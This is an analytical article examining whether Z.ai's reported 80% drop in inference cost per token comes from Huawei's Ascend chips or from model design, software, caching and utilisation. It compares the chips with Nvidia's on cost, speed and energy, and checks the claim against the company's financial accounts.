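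These numbers are only illustrative. BestHub doesn't explain what the yearly costs cover, and its cluster sizes imply a much faster 950PR, at 86% of the H100's speed. The result also depends on what an H100 costs in China, where export controls make it scarce. If a company elsewhere could run one for $2 an hour, its tokens would cost $0.56 per million, less than on either Huawei chip. So Chinese chips can match Nvidia's on cost for buyers in China even if they don't for buyers in the United States.

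Engineering adds a cost per token that falls as traffic grows. vLLM-Ascend still lacks some of the features available on Nvidia chips, as Yu notes, so operators may have to build them themselves. At Z.ai's average pay, 100 engineers cost about $15 million a year. That adds 0.4 cents per million tokens at 10 trillion tokens a day, roughly the traffic in the August test of GLM-5.3-Flash. For a company with the same team and a hundredth of the traffic, it would add about 40 cents per million.

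### Speed and energy compared with Nvidia's chips

Analysts disagree about how Huawei's newest chips compare with the H100. Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950 delivers roughly half the H100's performance and expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites a Chinese view that places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200. Both could be right, but for different workloads. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, which helps it serve large models even if it computes more slowly.

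*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate, based on modeling the speed of three large Chinese models on both companies' chips. In its model, one Nvidia GB300 has 2.9 to 3.3 times the inference throughput of an Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's Ascend 950 for decode and training. The 950DT would need to cost 30% to 34% as much per hour to match the GB300's cost per token. In a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly counted four Huawei chips as equal to one of Nvidia's. Cunningham considers that ratio reasonable for inference but estimates a gap of eight to ten times for training.

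According to Cunningham's model, the 950DT uses about as much energy per token as the GB300, while the older 910C uses about three times as much. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports measurements of nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt, including data center overhead, for another Nvidia chip, the B200, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At that rate, a million tokens take 0.56 kilowatt-hours, which costs about 4 cents at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A chip that needed three times the energy would use 13 cents' worth of electricity at that price, but 5 cents' worth at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cheap power can therefore make up for most of an inefficient chip's extra electricity cost. Z.ai has not disclosed what it or its suppliers pay for power, including at the 1-gigawatt data center.

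The research firm SemiAnalysis has also tested Huawei's chips directly. Shan and colleagues at the firm found that the 950DT had working, optimized software for DeepSeek-V4 on the day of the model's release, as Nvidia's chips did and AMD's did not. They planned to compare Huawei's chips with the H200 and B200 on the same benchmark. In October, SemiAnalysis published microbenchmarks of the 950PR. These time individual operations, so calculating a cost per token from them also requires prices and a realistic mix of requests.

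### Why "Nvidia's cost" is not one number

A claim that Chinese chips match Nvidia's on cost is hard to assess without knowing which Nvidia chip is being compared and the speed each user gets. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, based on July prices, compares systems running DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 200 tokens per second per user. A million tokens cost $1.41 on the B300 and $5.92 on the GB200, so a Chinese system at $3 would cost about half as much as the GB200 but about twice as much as the B300.

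Generating answers more slowly costs much less per token because the operator can batch more users together. In Shan and colleagues' tests, a million output tokens from the same model cost $0.156 on the GB300 at 50 tokens per second per user. On AMD's MI355X, going from 66 to 188 tokens per second raised the cost more than eightfold, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*. Z.ai could therefore appear to match Nvidia's cost by comparing a slow service on Chinese chips with a fast one on Nvidia's. It has not published the speed it used for its claim.

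Even a very cheap chip can cost more per token than an expensive one if it is slow enough. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* compares Nvidia and AMD chips running GLM-5.3 at 150 tokens per second per user. Nvidia's were up to five times cheaper per token, and AMD's would have cost more even if the chips had been free, because the operator would still have to pay for power and hosting. SemiAnalysis blames AMD's software, not its hardware. The test didn't include Chinese chips, but they could have the same problem wherever their software is immature.

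### Savings that do not come from the chip

According to Yicai Global, Z.ai attributes the 80% fall to better model architecture and inference infrastructure rather than to cheaper chips. Many of these improvements would also lower its costs on Nvidia chips.

**Model design.** GLM-5.3-Flash needs 55% less arithmetic per token than GLM-5 on any chip, and its attention also lowers the cost of processing long texts. DeepSeek reports similar savings for V4, which needs 73% fewer operations per token and 90% less cache memory than V3.2. Tech Buzz China attributes these savings mainly to better algorithms. DeepSeek also expects savings from hardware, since it has tied further price cuts for V4 Pro to the supply of Huawei's Ascend 950 systems.

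**Software.** Z.ai reports that it tripled the performance of its service on the same Chinese chips, which would cut the cost per token by two thirds. The chips' main weakness was their memory capacity and bandwidth. Z.ai's engine, built on top of SGLang, does extra arithmetic to reduce memory traffic and sends more data between chips to save memory. It also runs image processing, prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. An AI agent based on GLM-5.3 helped write the kernels, and Z.ai says this halved the development time.

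Some of this work is specific to Chinese chips, but software improves on Nvidia's chips too. The output per megawatt of Nvidia's B200 rose about 1.7-fold in the six weeks after DeepSeek-V4's release, on the same hardware. AMD's MI355X improved more than 100-fold in 26 days, but the service had started out too slow to be usable. A large gain can therefore mean that the first version was poor, and Z.ai did not publish its starting speed.

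Together, the smaller model and the faster software could account for the whole 80%. If a token needs 45% of the arithmetic and the chips do three times as much work, the cost falls to 0.45 ÷ 3, or 15% of the original, even if chip prices stay the same. This is only an illustration, because Z.ai served the older GLM-4.7 in January and still serves several larger models alongside GLM-5.3-Flash.

**Caching.** When coding agents resend text, reusing the stored results for it costs very little. If the reused share of tokens rises from 50% to 80%, the share that needs full processing falls from 50% to 20%, and the average cost per token can fall by up to 60%. In SemiAnalysis' test with recorded agent sessions, serving on the MI355X cost as little as $0.006 per million tokens. At $1.50 per chip-hour, that is about 69,000 tokens per second from each chip, which almost certainly includes many reused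 tokens. Z.ai doesn't say whether its cost per token counts reused tokens.

A rented chip costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so fuller use lowers the cost per token. The August test, at about 10 trillion tokens a day, ran on more than 100,000 Chinese chips, according to All About Industries' *Zhipu is running a new AI model*. If Z.ai had rented 100,000 chips at the 950PR's price of $1.21 an hour and used them only for the test, each million tokens would have cost $0.28. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day with DeepSeek's V4 Flash model. At that rate, the test would have needed at most 15,000 chips and cost $0.03 to $0.04 per million tokens.

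The gap suggests that Z.ai's chips were slower than Cunningham assumed, or that many were idle or serving other models. Z.ai charges $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash. Those prices would be profitable if serving cost 4 cents but probably not if it cost 28, since most of a coding agent's tokens are input. They don't show which cost is right, though, because a company can sell below cost to attract users.

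### What Z.ai's accounts show

The gross margin of Z.ai's cloud business rose from −0.4% in the first half of 2025 to 24.6% a year later. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after direct costs, which for this business are mostly computing fees. Z.ai attributes the rise to spreading fixed costs over more tokens, higher prices and better engineering, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

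Over the same period, the whole company's margin fell from 50.0% to 26.4%, mainly because cloud services, which have lower margins than installations at customers' sites, grew from 15% of revenue to 87%. If each business had kept its 2025 margin, the shift to cloud services alone would have cut the company's margin to about 8%. The cloud business's margin rose enough to keep the overall figure well above that, even though the margin on installations fell from 59.1% to 37.9%.

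The accounts confirm that the cloud business became more profitable, but they don't show that cost per token fell by 80%. Direct costs were about 81% of cloud revenue in 2025, and Z.ai reports that its average API price roughly doubled between the start of 2026 and August. If each token had also cost 80% less, direct costs would have fallen to about 8% of revenue, leaving a margin of about 92%.

Timing explains part of the difference, since the reported margin covers January to June and GLM-5.3-Flash and its new engine came in August. Customers may also not have paid twice as much per token on average, because many use subscriptions. Z.ai's cloud revenue averaged about 27 million yuan a month in the second half of 2025, and the annual rate it reported for August implies about 900 million a month, roughly 33 times as much. Token traffic grew more than 40-fold from the start of the year, so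 revenue per token probably didn't rise.

An 80% cost reduction across all traffic would have brought the cloud margin to around 80% by August, even if revenue per token stayed flat or fell slightly. If the second-half margin turns out much lower, the cost reduction probably applies only to Z.ai's most efficient models or clusters.

An unnamed brokerage concluded that Z.ai had shown Chinese chips to be economical under heavy real traffic, according to CFi.CN's *智谱中报验证Token经济闭环 国产算力推理进入盈利兑现期* (2026). The brokerage treats a 14-fold rise in Z.ai's "compute multiplier" as a leap in what each unit of computing produces. But Z.ai defines the multiplier as cloud revenue per yuan spent on computing, including training. Cloud revenue grew 28-fold, so total spending on computing roughly doubled. Most of the multiplier's rise could have come from selling far more tokens while training costs grew slowly,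 which would have raised it on Nvidia chips too.
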